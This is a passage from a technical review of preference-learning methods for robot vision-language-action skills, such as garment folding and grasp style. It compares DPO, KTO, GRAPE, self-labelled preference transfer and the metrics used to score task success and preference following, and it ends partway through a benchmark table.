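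The comparison between preference methods is fairer because all four used the same kinds of data and the same starting point. RKO beat DPO in eight of nine tasks, by an average of 0.14. DPO's poor results show that the extra data and the better starting point don't guarantee an improvement.

RKO's lead over KTO is only 0.026 on average, and a second experiment shows that it is fragile. Moletta and colleagues varied the number of preferred demonstrations from 20 to 95 on one trouser fold and one sleeve fold, and included a version of RKO with all similarity weights set to 1, which in theory makes it essentially KTO. This version did consistently worse than full RKO, yet KTO itself beat full RKO on the sleeve fold with 35 and with 65 demonstrations. Whether the weights appear to help therefore depends on which of two nearly identical methods is used as the baseline, so variation between training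 runs may be as large as the effect of the weights.

The preferences in this study concern how the robot folds a garment, since all three folds are acceptable, but nobody who wanted trousers folded a particular way judged the results. Most failures occurred when the robot reached a situation unlike its training data, often after an imprecise movement or a wrong first action, so a low score often means that the robot folded clumsily, not that it chose the rejected fold.

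### GRAPE: automatic rankings of whole rollouts

*GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration of DPO-style training on a VLA. It used OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter model that outputs actions as tokens. The model's action probabilities are therefore directly available and don't have to be approximated from noise prediction.

GRAPE compares whole rollouts that start from the same state. The log-probability ratio of a rollout is the sum of the ratios for its individual actions:

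log( π_θ(rollout) / π_ref(rollout) ) = Σ_t log( π_θ(a_t | o_t) / π_ref(a_t | o_t) )

If training makes each of a rollout's 100 actions 1% more probable, the whole rollout becomes 2.7 times as probable. The method works without identifying which action made the rollout better. But the loss also raises the probability of any poor actions in a preferred rollout, such as a clumsy grasp that the robot then corrected.

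The rollouts are ranked automatically rather than by a person. A vision-language model splits the task into stages, and another model marks important points in the scene. A language model then writes a cost function for each stage, for example a cost for passing close to an obstacle. The external score is the product of e^(−cost) over the stages, so costs of 0.1 and 0.5 give a score of 0.55. This product equals e raised to minus the total cost, so a high cost in the first stage counts as much as the same cost in the last, although the researchers say that the product captures how early stages affect later ones.

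The final score adds a bonus for completing the task and the log-probability the skill assigns to the rollout to the external score. The log-probability term favours what the skill already tends to do, which works against an expert who prefers a manner the skill rarely produces. GRAPE then pairs the highest-scoring rollouts with the lowest-scoring ones, trains on the pairs, and repeats this with new rollouts.

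In 300 real-world trials over 30 tasks, GRAPE succeeded 50.3% of the time on average, compared with 32.3% for ordinary fine-tuning and 39.3% for DPO applied to individual steps. The abstract's gains of 51.79% on familiar tasks and 58.20% on unseen ones are relative to the earlier success rate. On familiar real tasks, for example, success rose by 22.5 percentage points, from 45% to 67.5%.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues also trained versions with costs that favoured safety or efficiency. The table gives the share of rollouts with a collision, the average number of steps and the success rate.

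| Training | Real: collisions | Real: steps | Real: success | Simulated: collisions | Simulated: steps | Simulated: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 53.3% | 142 | 34.6% | 66.5% | 73 | 27.5% |
| GRAPE, task completion | 38.6% | 132 | 58.5% | 59.5% | 70 | 42.5% |
| GRAPE, safety | 29.8% | 146 | 54.3% | 46.0% | 74 | 37.0% |
| GRAPE, efficiency | 58.5% | 126 | 51.7% | 57.5% | 65 | 38.5% |

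The safety version reduced real-world collisions by 23.5 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Training for task completion alone reduced them by 14.7 points, so most of the improvement came from a more capable skill. The safety costs account for the remaining 8.8 points in the real world and for 13.5 points in simulation. The safety version's success rate was 4 to 6 points lower than the task-completion version's.

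Zhang, Zheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with an obstacle placed between a box and a pot. The task-completion version puts the box in the pot but hits the obstacle, while the safety version avoids it. Avoiding collisions is a preference about how the task is done, but the only human input was the choice of safety as the objective. The researchers used a language model's cost function to rank the rollouts by safety and did not check whether a user would have ranked them the same way.

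### Action Preference Optimization: learning from takeovers

In GRAPE, both rollouts in a pair start from the same state. This is hard to arrange on a real robot, which can't undo a mistake such as dropping a cup. *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses single labels, as in KTO, and gets them from moments when a human operator takes over. It labels the robot's last ten actions before the takeover as bad, and the robot's other actions and the operator's corrections as good.

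The method also addresses a problem specific to VLAs that output tokens. The training loss counts a wrong token as an error without considering whether it would move the arm one millimetre too far or ten centimetres. Xia and colleagues convert the tokens back into movements and measure how far each predicted movement is from the recorded one. A good action gets more weight when the skill's prediction is far from it, and a bad action gets more weight when the prediction is close.

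They trained OpenVLA on four simulated tasks with 300 demonstrations each, then collected 50 rollouts with takeovers per task. In a separate experiment, they moved an object, changed the background or changed an object's texture in three of the tasks. They then trained on 20 rollouts with takeovers and 20 old demonstrations, and tested the skills in both the changed and the original scenes. The table gives average success rates.

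| Method | Four tasks | Changed scenes | Original scenes, after training on changed ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 40.5% | 21.3% | 39.3% |
| Copying, takeovers included | 39.0% | 22.7% | 30.7% |
| DPO with artificial bad actions | 37.0% | 14.0% | 33.3% |
| GRAPE's loss | 41.5% | 19.3% | 35.3% |
| KTO | 44.5% | 24.0% | 39.3% |
| Action Preference Optimization | 48.0% | 28.0% | 45.3% |

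The paper reports an average of 43.5% for KTO on the four tasks, but its per-task figures average 44.5%. The new method's lead over KTO is therefore 3.5 points, and nearly all of it comes from a coffee-making task, where the method reached 60% and KTO 48%. The success rates are all multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 trials per task. With that many trials, a 3.5-point gap could easily be due to chance.

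Xia and colleagues also tested a real robot arm that picks up a square block and fits it onto a stick. Success rose from 65% to 85% (13 to 17 of 20 trials). With the stick in new positions, success rose from 25% to 55%.

The "preference" in the method's name refers, in these experiments, to task success. The operator took over when the robot was about to fail, and the researchers measured only whether it finished the task. The same labels could express a preference about how the robot does the task if, for example, an operator took over whenever it held a cup by the rim, but Xia and colleagues did not test this.

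### Failure modes

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected examples, so it can improve while the skill gets worse at both. In the earlier example, the error on the preferred chunk fell to 0.04 and σ reached 0.55. If that error instead rises to 0.06 and the error on the rejected chunk rises to 0.09, the value inside σ is 0.3 and σ is 0.57. The loss is then lower, even though the skill is worse at the preferred fold. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) reports this effect in image models, where penalizing the rejected sample too strongly can also degrade the preferred one. Folding seems vulnerable too, because a preferred and a rejected fold share many movements, such as lowering the gripper to the cloth.

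Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues found a related failure in a small two-dimensional experiment, with good examples in one cluster and bad examples in another nearby. A curve like the one in DPO pushed the model so far from the bad cluster that it also left the good one. A robot with this problem would avoid the unwanted fold but move the cloth somewhere that isn't part of any fold. KTO's curve better balanced avoiding the bad examples with staying close to the good ones.

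A direct safeguard is to track the error on preferred demonstrations not used in training, and to stop training if it rises. Moletta and colleagues instead tested the version of each preference-trained skill with the largest difference in implied reward between preferred and rejected demonstrations. That difference can also grow while the errors on both kinds of demonstration rise.

Too little data is another risk. With only 20 preferred demonstrations of the first trouser fold, RKO did worst of all the methods, and the robot often got into situations it could not recover from. The disadvantage disappeared as the researchers added demonstrations. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues trained their image model on far more data, about 238,000 good and 691,000 bad examples. Methods that worked at that scale may need different settings with 60 of each.

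Rejected examples can also fail to represent the mistakes a robot actually makes. For their DPO baseline, Xia and colleagues created rejected actions by adding random noise to the skill's own predictions. After training, the skill did worse on the four tasks than before, which they attribute to the lack of real mistakes in the data. Learning to avoid shaky movements doesn't teach a skill which end of the trousers to pick up first.

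The most useful rejected example differs from the preferred one only in the way the expert cares about. To simulate a user who likes red, Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues labelled reddened copies of pictures as good and the originals as bad, and the trained model produced redder pictures with little other change. A robot operator can approximate such a pair by demonstrating the same task twice from nearly the same start, once with a low grasp and once with a high one. If the rejected demonstrations were also recorded on another day or by another operator, the skill may also learn to avoid other differences, such as that operator's habits.

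Training on a new preference can also damage earlier abilities. In the experiment with changed scenes, success in the original scenes fell from 39.3% to 30.7% with copying and to 33.3% with DPO, but didn't change with KTO. All the preference methods use a reference policy to limit this damage, but it didn't prevent the drop under DPO. Moletta and colleagues scored each skill only on its preferred fold, so their results don't show whether the skill could still do the fold the reference policy had learned, which another person in the household may want.

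## Making a skill follow a named preference on new tasks

One robot can fold trousers differently for two people if its skill takes each person's preference as an input. Both people give the same task instruction, such as "fold the trousers", and each adds their own preference, such as "bring the hems up first". The policy π(A | o) then becomes π(A | o, ℓ, c), where ℓ is the task instruction and c specifies the preference.

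The skill is trained by behaviour cloning on demonstrations, each paired with an instruction that names the preference it shows. This needs no reward model or rejected examples. In the earlier example, the skill learns "left leg first" from the 70 demonstrations that begin with the left trouser leg and "right leg first" from the 30 that begin with the right, so it can begin either way on request. Torne and colleagues do something similar with target scores on named axes.

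Wrong labels limit how well this works, especially for the rarer style. If one label in ten is wrong, 27 of the 34 demonstrations labelled "right leg first" begin with the right leg and 7 begin with the left. A skill that reproduces this mix follows the request 79% of the time, compared with 95% for "left leg first".

### Where the labels come from

Most robot datasets describe only the goal, such as "pick up the cup". In *FineVLA*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) added descriptions of how the robot reached it. They gathered 972,247 recorded executions from ten public datasets, grouped the near-duplicates and kept 47,159 representative ones. A vision-language model drafted a step-by-step description from frames of each recording, and human annotators corrected it against the video. The descriptions cover ten dimensions, including which arm acts, where the gripper makes contact, the path it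 takes and how the robot recovers from failures. The average text grew from 9 words to 97.

The human check matters because current models are unreliable at describing how a robot moves. Hu and colleagues tested general-purpose models on questions about contact and approach in a separate set of videos, and the best one answered 61% correctly. A model they fine-tuned on the corrected descriptions answered 69% correctly.

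Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Instruct Your Robot*, label demonstrations with a vision-language model alone. The model writes up to two sentences about each segment on each of four aspects: the motion, the layout of the scene, the pose of the arm and the purpose of the segment. Each call costs less than a cent, so the researchers could label more than a million recordings. When the robot runs, a small model called the instructor writes similar text based on the task and an image of the scene. The method raised success on simulated kitchen tasks by 5 percentage points. However, the instructor learned to favour whichever kind of description had led to the most successes, so its text is meant to help the robot complete the task, not to reflect a user's wishes. The researchers did not measure whether the robot followed a requested preference.

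Some labels come directly from the recording, such as π0.7's speed label, which is the episode's length rounded to the nearest 500 time steps. Training omits the speed, quality and mistake labels together in 15% of examples, so the model can also run without them. The labels make mediocre demonstrations useful. In a laundry test, a version trained without them could get worse as the researchers added lower-quality data, while the version with them kept improving. At run time, though, Ai and colleagues always request quality 5, no mistakes and a speed near the fast end of the demonstrations, rather than using the labels to let each user choose a style.

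Hu and colleagues tested whether a robot follows such instructions. They kept the scene nearly fixed, changed one detail of the request, and ran ten trials per variant on a real two-armed robot. The table shows scores out of 100 after training on plain goal instructions only, on an equal mix of plain and detailed instructions, and on detailed instructions only.

| Detail that changed | Plain only | Equal mix | Detailed only |
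|---|---|---|---|
| Approach from above or from the side | 60 | 78 | 70 |
| Direction of rotation | 76 | 86 | 80 |
| Left or right arm | 60 | 64 | 60 |
| Object standing or lying | 24 | 47 | 41 |
| Object colour | 22 | 40 | 25 |

These scores give partial credit for each completed subgoal, so 78 does not mean that the robot approached from the requested side in 78% of trials. A robot that chose the wrong side may still have earned credit for other steps. Colour determines which object the robot handles, so it is part of the goal. Among the execution preferences, approach direction improved most clearly, by 18 points, while the choice of arm barely improved.

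The equal mix did best overall. Hu and colleagues suggest that the robot learns the goal from plain instructions and the manner from detailed ones, and that long descriptions differ too much from the way people normally give commands. When they asked the left arm to put an object in the right-hand bowl, a pairing absent from the training data, the best score was 10 out of 100.

### Preferences that come in degrees

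Words such as "gently" and "firmly" name the ends of a scale but not the points in between. TacStyle, by Robledo and colleagues, replaces such words with a number, z. A network called the style encoder computes z from a whole demonstration, and the skill receives z along with the robot's observations. The encoder and the skill learn together by behaviour cloning. Gentle and firm wipes involve different actions in similar situations, so the skill can predict the actions well only if z carries information about the style.

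A second term in the loss spaces the numbers evenly:

( |z_i − z_j| − β · d_ij )²

Here d_ij is the average distance between the robot's states in demonstrations i and j, and β is a scale factor that the program also learns. Suppose a medium wipe is 0.1 away from both the gentlest and the firmest wipe, and those two are 0.2 apart. If β is 5, this term is zero when the three wipes have z values of 0, 0.5 and 1. A change in z then produces a proportional change in the wipe.

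After training, a language model turns the user's words into a value of z. It receives the allowed range, a label for each end and the current value. In the prompt, the researchers instruct it to move z by 10–20% of the range for "slightly" and 30–40% for "much". If the range is 0 to 1 and z is 0.5, a request for slightly more pressure moves z to between 0.6 and 0.7. The researchers chose these percentages themselves and did not learn them from users.

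Robledo and colleagues trained one skill on 30 simulated wipes at five heights above the table, and another on 15 real T-shirt folds at three levels of tightness. The folding robot held one shoulder of the shirt and a person held the other. A second language model simulated the user and requested styles, including some between those in the training data. TacStyle came closest to the requested style in both tasks, using labels for only the two extremes. Skills that took the words directly came close only when the researchers labelled every style in the data, and did worst when they labelled just the extremes. The even spacing mattered for folding but made little difference to wiping.

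TacStyle also handled relative requests better than the skills that took words directly. When the researchers started from the tightest fold and asked five times in a row for a slightly looser one, TacStyle loosened the fold each time. The other skills ended up with similar folds whether the request was for tighter or looser.

Each TacStyle skill covers one task and varies along one axis, so it can't follow a preference that combines two axes, such as "firmly but slowly". The number represents pressure only if the demonstrations differ mainly in pressure.

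### How fine-tuning weakens control

A skill that grasps low on request in familiar tasks usually needs demonstrations of a new task before it can do that task reliably. Fine-tuning on those demonstrations can remove its response to the request, because the images alone may be enough to predict the actions. Zhang and Bisk (2026), in *Flatness Preserves Instruction Following in Vision-Language-Action Models*, call the result instruction blindness and write it as

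π(A | o, ℓ′) ≈ π(A | o)

Given a new instruction ℓ′, the skill acts as it would have without one.

Huang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Lock-In*, studied this by fine-tuning π0.5 on 80 or 100 demonstrations per task and then changing one detail of the instruction, such as the left plate to the right plate. Their remedy has two parts. During fine-tuning, a penalty keeps the image-processing weights close to their original values. When the robot runs, the program computes the skill's output v for both the old and the new instruction, then exaggerates the difference:

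v = v_old + w · (v_new − v_old)

Suppose the old instruction would move the gripper 3 cm to the right, and the new one, which asks for the left plate, would still move it 2 cm to the right. With w at 4, the result is 3 + 4 × (2 − 3) = −1, or 1 cm to the left. The real program applies this correction at each denoising step for an action chunk.

In three tasks that named a new object, the robot succeeded in 50 of 60 trials with the penalty alone and in 55 when the exaggeration was added. In four tasks that required a new location, it succeeded in none of 80 trials with the penalty alone and in 51 with both. The skill had therefore kept some response to the new location, but too little to change what the robot did.

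Other remedies change the training or repair the model afterwards. Zhang and Bisk use sharpness-aware minimisation. At each training step, the program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there and applies it to the unshifted weights. This favours solutions where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. On three simulated benchmarks, the method raised success on changed instructions by a relative 56% to 217% over standard fine-tuning on the same data. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) describes a way to restore lost language abilities by merging model weights after fine-tuning, with no further training.

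The tests by Huang and colleagues and by Zhang and Bisk mainly concern which object or place the robot goes to. A skill that retains the learned meaning of "grasp low" has an advantage on a new task, but it still cannot identify which of the new demonstrations show a low grasp.

### Self-Labeled Preference Transfer

Hong and colleagues' method, Self-Labeled Preference Transfer, supplies the missing labels with a recogniser that learns from old tasks. It starts with demonstrations of several source tasks, each with a true preference label, and trains one vision-language model to do two jobs.

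The first job is to act. The model receives an instruction that includes the preference, and it predicts the demonstrated actions. The second job is to recognise preferences. The model receives three camera frames from a demonstration, the position and orientation of the robot's hand in each, and a question such as "Did the robot grasp the object low or high?" It answers with a single token. The combined loss is

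L = L_act + 0.5 · L_rec

where L_act measures the errors in the actions and L_rec the errors in the answers.

For a new task, the researchers freeze one copy of the model and use it to answer the question for every new demonstration. They add each answer to that demonstration's instruction, then fine-tune another copy on these demonstrations using only the action loss. Freezing the first copy keeps its answers from changing during fine-tuning. Only the fine-tuned copy runs on the robot.

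The simulated tests cover five axes, each with two values. For each axis, scripts generated 1,600 demonstrations of eight source tasks and 100 demonstrations of a new task, 50 for each value. In the new task, the robot picked up and placed objects that did not appear together in the source tasks. The baseline, ordinary fine-tuning, was trained on the same labelled source demonstrations but had no recogniser, so it was adapted to the new task with the bare instruction. Each success and following rate in the table comes from 300 rollouts, 150 for each of the two requests.

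| Axis | Recogniser accuracy | Following: ordinary | Following: self-labelled | Success: ordinary | Success: self-labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp low or high | 100% | 59% | 90% | 92% | 95% |
| Release low or high | 100% | 53% | 81% | 89% | 91% |
| Pass an obstacle near or far | 92% | 57% | 75% | 85% | 82% |
| Grasp from the side or top | 100% | 61% | 90% | 94% | 92% |
| Place at centre or corner | 90% | 67% | 83% | 80% | 86% |
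| Average | 96.4% | 59.4% | 83.8% | 88.0% | 89.2% |

The abstract gives 84.8% for average following, but the figures for the five axes average 83.8%.

A skill that ignores the request still matches it about 50% of the time, so the scores are easier to interpret relative to that level. A skill would score about 84%, as the self-labelled one did, if it responded to the request in 68% of rollouts and ignored it in the rest. The baseline's 59.4% corresponds to responding in only 19% of rollouts. Self-labelling restored most of the control, but in about one rollout in six the robot still did the opposite of the request or something that met neither description.

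Hong and colleagues also tested transfer between different kinds of task on a real robot arm. One skill learned to pass near or far from an obstacle while carrying objects, then had to do the same while pushing a bowl. Another learned direct and bank shots in air hockey, then had to play them in billiards. The source and new tasks had 100 demonstrations each. The self-labelled skills followed the request in 37 of 40 trials, with all three misses in billiards, compared with 21 of 40 for ordinary fine-tuning. A 95% interval for this difference is about 23 to 57 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The self-labelled skills completed the task in 38 trials, compared with 36 for fine-tuning.

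In a separate simulated test, each request combined a release height with a placement. With four possible combinations, a skill that ignored the request would match both parts about 25% of the time. The self-labelled skill matched both parts in 93.8% of 160 rollouts, and in 88.8% it matched both and completed the task. The same source model fine-tuned without labels reached only 42.5% and 40.0% on these measures, although both skills completed the task in 90.6% of rollouts. The training data contained all four combinations, so this test does not show whether the skill could combine preferences in a new way.

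### Why the labels matter

The self-labelled skill also differs from the baseline in that it learned to recognise preferences during source training. To separate the two effects, Hong and colleagues took the jointly trained source model and changed only what happened on the new task, for both placement and grasp height. The table also gives the share of correct labels in each case, which is about half for shuffled labels.

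| Training on the new task | Placement: correct labels | Placement: following | Placement: success | Grasp: correct labels | Grasp: following | Grasp: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80% | 67% | – | 88% | 85% |
| No preference labels | – | 52% | 69% | – | 50% | 95% |
| Shuffled labels | about 50% | 50% | 66% | about 50% | 55% | 92% |
| Off-the-shelf model's labels | 59% | 60% | 70% | 51% | 50% | 93% |
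| Recogniser's labels | 90% | 83% | 86% | 100% | 90% | 95% |
| True labels, 10 demonstrations | 100% | 75% | 81% | 100% | 86% | 91% |
| True labels, 100 demonstrations | 100% | 98% | 84% | 100% | 96% | 98% |

Before any training on the new tasks, the source model followed the preference in 80% of rollouts on one task and 88% on the other, but it failed the task itself more often. Ordinary fine-tuning, without labels, raised success on the grasping task by 10 points but reduced preference following to about chance on both tasks.

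Shuffled labels did no better, so the extra words don't help by themselves. The skill has to be trained on "grasp low" paired with demonstrations of low grasps. Results with the off-the-shelf model's poor labels support this, since the rate at which the skill followed the named preference stayed within a point of the labels' accuracy, as one would expect if it copies its labelled data faithfully. However, the off-the-shelf model had only images, while the recogniser also had the position of the robot's hand, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the recogniser's accuracy came from source training.

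For grasp height, the recogniser labelled all 100 demonstrations correctly, yet the skill followed the named preference 90% of the time when trained with its labels and 96% when trained with the true ones. Both versions had the same labels, demonstrations and starting model, so the 6-point gap must come from chance in training or testing, or from an unreported difference. Other gaps of that size in the table therefore mean little. The gap for placement is larger, at 15 points, and the 10% of labels that were wrong probably explain much of it.

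Without labels, this skill can also learn a grasp between the two styles, because it outputs a single action chunk and is trained to reduce absolute error. If half of the demonstrations grasp at 25% of the object's height and half at 75%, every height from 25% to 75% has the same average error, so training can settle on any of them. The scoring counts each grasp as low or high, so a following rate near 50% could include many grasps near the middle.

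At ten seconds each, a person could label 100 demonstrations in about 17 minutes and get following of 96% to 98% with these true labels. An operator who records new demonstrations can also note each one's style at the time. Self-labelling is more useful for large collections that already contain varied behaviour, or for many tasks and axes at once.

### Limits of the transfer results

The user can ask only for preferences named in the source tasks. Most of the experiments offer two values, and the recogniser has to pick one even if a demonstration shows neither. It would label a grasp at the middle of a mug as "low" or "high". Hong and colleagues suggest letting the recogniser abstain, but have not tested this.

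The wanted behaviour also has to appear in the new demonstrations. If they all show a high grasp, the recogniser can label them correctly, but the skill still gets no example of a low grasp on the new task. Anyone who wants both styles has to make sure the data includes both before training starts.

Scripts, rather than human experts, produced every demonstration in the simulated experiments, with grasps in two clearly separate ranges of height. People's grasps would probably also fall between those ranges, making the labels less certain and the skill's two styles less distinct. The researchers also chose the preferences in the robot experiments. The results show that control over a named style can carry over to a new task, but not that the style matches what a particular user means by the name. Broader tests are becoming possible, since the benchmark by Li and colleagues has separate suites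 for combined preferences, conflicts, and growing numbers of tasks and layouts.

### Choosing between a fixed skill and one that switches

A skill fixed to one expert suits a preference that rarely changes, such as a laboratory's rule that the gripper must never touch the rim of a glass. Following such a rule should not depend on someone remembering to add a phrase to the instruction. Fixed training also suits preferences that the expert recognises but can't name, because the expert can give comparisons and good-or-bad labels without describing the preference. If the existing demonstrations contain several styles, a recogniser can still help by finding the demonstrations to keep.

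A skill that switches between preferences on request suits several users, or one user whose wishes depend on the situation. Users who change their minds can change a phrase without having the skill retrained. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) gives some support for adapting the words instead of the skill. In simulation, learning what instructions to give a VLA from ten successful rollouts per task matched or beat fine-tuning the VLA on fifty, and it remained effective in unfamiliar scenes where fine-tuning lowered success. However, those experiments measured task success, and learned instructions help with a preference only if the VLA can already respond to it.

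When either a fixed skill or a switching skill could be used, the expected mix of requests can decide between them. Suppose that both complete the task equally often and that the fixed skill always shows its one style. If 70% of requests are for low grasps, a skill fixed to low grasps satisfies 70% of requests, while a switching skill with a following rate of 84% satisfies 84%. The fixed skill satisfies more requests only when over 84% of them are for its style, and even then people who want the other style never get it.

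## Scoring rollouts for task success and preference

The 84% in that comparison is a following rate, and it depends on how someone decides whether a grasp was low. An operator can judge a few dozen rollouts by watching them, but Hong and colleagues needed 3,000 simulated rollouts to compare two skills on five axes, so they scored them with a program.

### Setting a threshold

To score a preference automatically, a program needs a quantity it can compute from the recorded motion and a threshold that separates one style from the other. Researchers should set the threshold on data not used in the test, then freeze it before scoring the skill. Hong and colleagues set thresholds of 6.83 cm for grasp height and 15.01 cm for clearance this way.

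Measuring clearance takes more steps than measuring grasp height, which is one distance at one moment. The program picks the arm that travelled further and keeps the part of its horizontal path between 25% and 85% of the rollout. It draws a straight line between the two ends of that part and finds the path's greatest distance from the line. A distance above 15.01 cm counts as passing far from the obstacle.

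This calculation doesn't use the obstacle's position, so a path that curves towards the obstacle scores the same as one that curves away from it. A long hesitation before the robot lifts the object also shifts the 25% mark, and the program may then measure the reach for the object instead of the carrying. Watching a sample of recordings is the easiest way to catch such errors.

As with grasp height, two paths that differ by a few millimetres can fall on opposite sides of the threshold. This hardly matters for the scripted demonstrations, which either go directly or make a detour of 20 to 25 cm, but a trained skill can produce any path in between.

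Suppose a skill's grasp heights on the request "low" follow a bell curve with a mean of 6 cm and a standard deviation of 1 cm. A threshold of 6.83 cm gives a following rate of about 80% for "low", while a threshold of 7.5 cm gives 93% for the same grasps. The threshold therefore has to be fixed before anyone sees the rollouts, so that nobody can choose it to get a higher rate. It also helps to publish the measured heights, or to leave a gap and count grasps between, say, 6 and 8 cm as neither low nor high.

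### Success, following and joint success

For rollout n, let G_n be 1 if the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise, and let P_n be 1 if the rollout shows the requested preference and 0 otherwise. With N rollouts, the main measures are:

| Measure | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Σ G_n / N | How often does the robot finish the task? |
| Preference following | Σ P_n / N | How often does it act in the requested way? |
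| Joint success | Σ G_n P_n / N | How often does it do both at once? |
| Following among successes | Σ G_n P_n / Σ G_n | When it finishes, how often is that in the requested way? |

The first two rates don't determine joint success, but they do limit it. If S is task success, F is preference following and J is joint success, then

max(0, S + F − 1) ≤ J ≤ min(S, F)

With 90% task success and 84% preference following, J, the share of rollouts that do both, can be anywhere from 74% to 84%. Out of 100 rollouts, 10 fail the task. If all 10 failures are among the 84 that follow the preference, only 74 do both. If they are all among the 16 that don't follow it, 84 do both. The user doesn't get both about one time in four in the first case and one in six in the second.

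Hong and colleagues report joint success only for their test with two simultaneous preferences. For clearance, their self-labelled skill had 82% success and 75% following, so its joint success could be anywhere from 57% to 75%. The range widens as the rates fall. Before adapting to the new task, their two-preference skill succeeded in 33.8% of rollouts. Its joint success could have been anywhere from 0% to 33.8%, and the reported figure was 29.4%, near the top of that range.

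That skill also shows how the fourth measure can mislead. It followed both requests in 87% of its successful rollouts, but two thirds of its rollouts failed.

A robot can sometimes score well on preference following by doing nothing. An arm that never moves has a deviation of 0 cm, so the clearance rule would count it as passing near the obstacle unless the program excludes such rollouts. The rollout would not count toward joint success, which also requires completing the task.

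A test of a two-valued preference should request each value equally often, so that a skill that ignores the request scores 50%. If 80% of the requests are for "low", a skill that always grasps low scores 80%. How often the skill follows each request is also worth reporting separately, because an average of 84% could mean 84% on both, or 100% on "low" and 68% on "high", which is much worse for people who want high grasps.

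### Points for completed steps

Evaluators often score long tasks by giving points for each step, as in the cloth-folding study. Such scores distinguish a robot that slips at the last placement from one that never lifts the cloth. But an average of 0.5 over ten folds could come from five perfect folds and five complete failures, or from ten half-finished folds.

These scores also confuse how a robot does a task with whether it can do it, since the robot loses the same point for picking up the wrong corner as for dropping the right one. Recording whether each step was done the preferred way, done another valid way, or failed would separate the two with little extra work.

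### Distance to the expert's own motion

An expert who can't name a preference may still be able to show the motion, and one can then measure how far the robot's path is from the expert's. The usual method is dynamic time warping (DTW), which matches the moments of two recordings in order and may match one moment to several. If c(i, j) is the distance between the robot's position at moment i and the expert's at moment j, the program fills in a table with

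D(i, j) = c(i, j) + min( D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1) )

and the last entry is the DTW distance.

Suppose an expert lifts a cup and puts it down, passing through heights of 0, 10, 20, 10 and 0 cm. The robot does the same after a short wait, passing through 0, 0, 10, 20, 10 and 0 cm. Comparing the first five positions in order gives gaps of 0, 10, 10, 10 and 10 cm. Dynamic time warping (DTW) matches both of the robot's initial zeros to the expert's first position, so the distance is 0. Ignoring delays is useful when timing doesn't matter, but it makes DTW on positions useless for a preference such as "slow down".

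Researchers often convert the distance to a score between 0 and 1. *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses max(0, 1 − DTW/η), with η set to 20 for a robot arm and 100 for walking robots. *CosmoH2G* (2026), a dataset of human hand motions for transfer to robot grippers, divides the distance by the length of the sequence and then by a tolerance of 20% of the table's width. On a table one metre wide, an average gap of 10 cm scores 0.5, and an average gap of 20 cm or more scores 0. Doubling the tolerance would raise the score for a 10 cm gap to 0.75, so the score is hard to interpret without knowing the tolerance.

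The distance is easier to interpret alongside reference points. *Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations* (2022) also gives the DTW distance for a robot that stands still. The distance between two of the expert's own demonstrations would be a useful second reference, since a learned skill is unlikely to match the demonstrations more closely than they match each other.

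Recordings rarely begin and end at the same points, and correcting for this has side effects. Wen and colleagues let the match start and end anywhere along one of the two sequences. If that sequence is the demonstration, as the order in their formula suggests, a robot that stopped anywhere on the demonstrated path would have a distance of 0. Their separate task reward encourages the robot to keep moving. *Learning Depth Vision-Based Personalized Robot Navigation From Dynamic Demonstrations in Virtual Reality* (2022) counts the Fréchet distance only until the robot leaves the demonstrated path for a different goal, so the score for a robot that leaves early covers only a short stretch.

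Using several demonstrations avoids dependence on one recording. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025), for example, averages the DTW distance over many human recordings. But averaging can give a good rollout and a bad one the same score. Suppose half of the demonstrations pass 10 cm to the left of an obstacle's centre and half pass 10 cm to the right. A robot that always passes on the left is 0 cm from one group and 20 cm from the other, so its average distance is 10 cm. A robot that drives straight into the obstacle is 10 cm from both groups, so its average is also 10 cm. Using the distance to the nearest demonstration instead distinguishes the two robots, because it is 0 cm for the first and 10 cm for the second.

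A distance measure counts every difference from the demonstration equally, so even a perfect one wouldn't measure a preference. Suppose the expert wants a low grasp and demonstrates one, approaching the mug from the left. One robot grasps low but approaches from the right, and its path is 12 cm from the demonstration on average. Another copies the approach exactly but grasps 5 cm too high. This affects only the last tenth of the motion, so its path is 0.5 cm away on average. With a tolerance of 20 cm, the robot that grasped low, as the expert wanted, scores 0.40 and the other scores 0.975.

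Imitating a demonstration more closely can also make a robot worse at the task. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the version trained with the heaviest fixed weight on imitation scored highest on imitation but struggled to complete the tasks. Their method protects task performance, but they note that it still doesn't distinguish helpful features of a demonstration from harmful ones.

Little evidence exists on whether these distances agree with people's judgments. Dietzel and Martin (2024), in *Assessing Similarity Measures for the Evaluation of Human-Robot Motion Correspondence*, compared five measures with ratings by five dancers or choreographers and seven engineers, who watched a robot arm reproduce a dancer's movements. The kind of model the raters preferred also scored better under two variants of DTW that can compare bodies of different shapes. An older measure gave all the models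 nearly the same score. But the raters' preference came mostly from smoothness and natural appearance, and they rated the two kinds of model almost equally on how well the robot replicated the human's movement (2.53 and 2.56 out of 5 for one, 2.53 and 2.69 for the other). The agreement is therefore weak evidence that the DTW variants measure a match in style.

Trajectory distance works best when the expert cares about the whole path, or when the program compares only the part the expert cares about. *Learning Human-Robot Handshaking Preferences for Quadruped Robots* (2024) treats user satisfaction as its most important measure and reports dynamic time warping (DTW) distance separately, which avoids confusing the two.

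### How LIBERO-PeRM generates tasks and scores

The benchmark by Li and colleagues is the broadest attempt so far to score task success and preference separately. It adds the 37 preferences described earlier to LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks. Its 312 tasks fall into four groups, and a fifth group rewords some of them.

| Suite | Tasks | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| SinglePref | 100 | One preference at a time |
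| PrefScale | 100 | More demonstrations, new tasks and new layouts |
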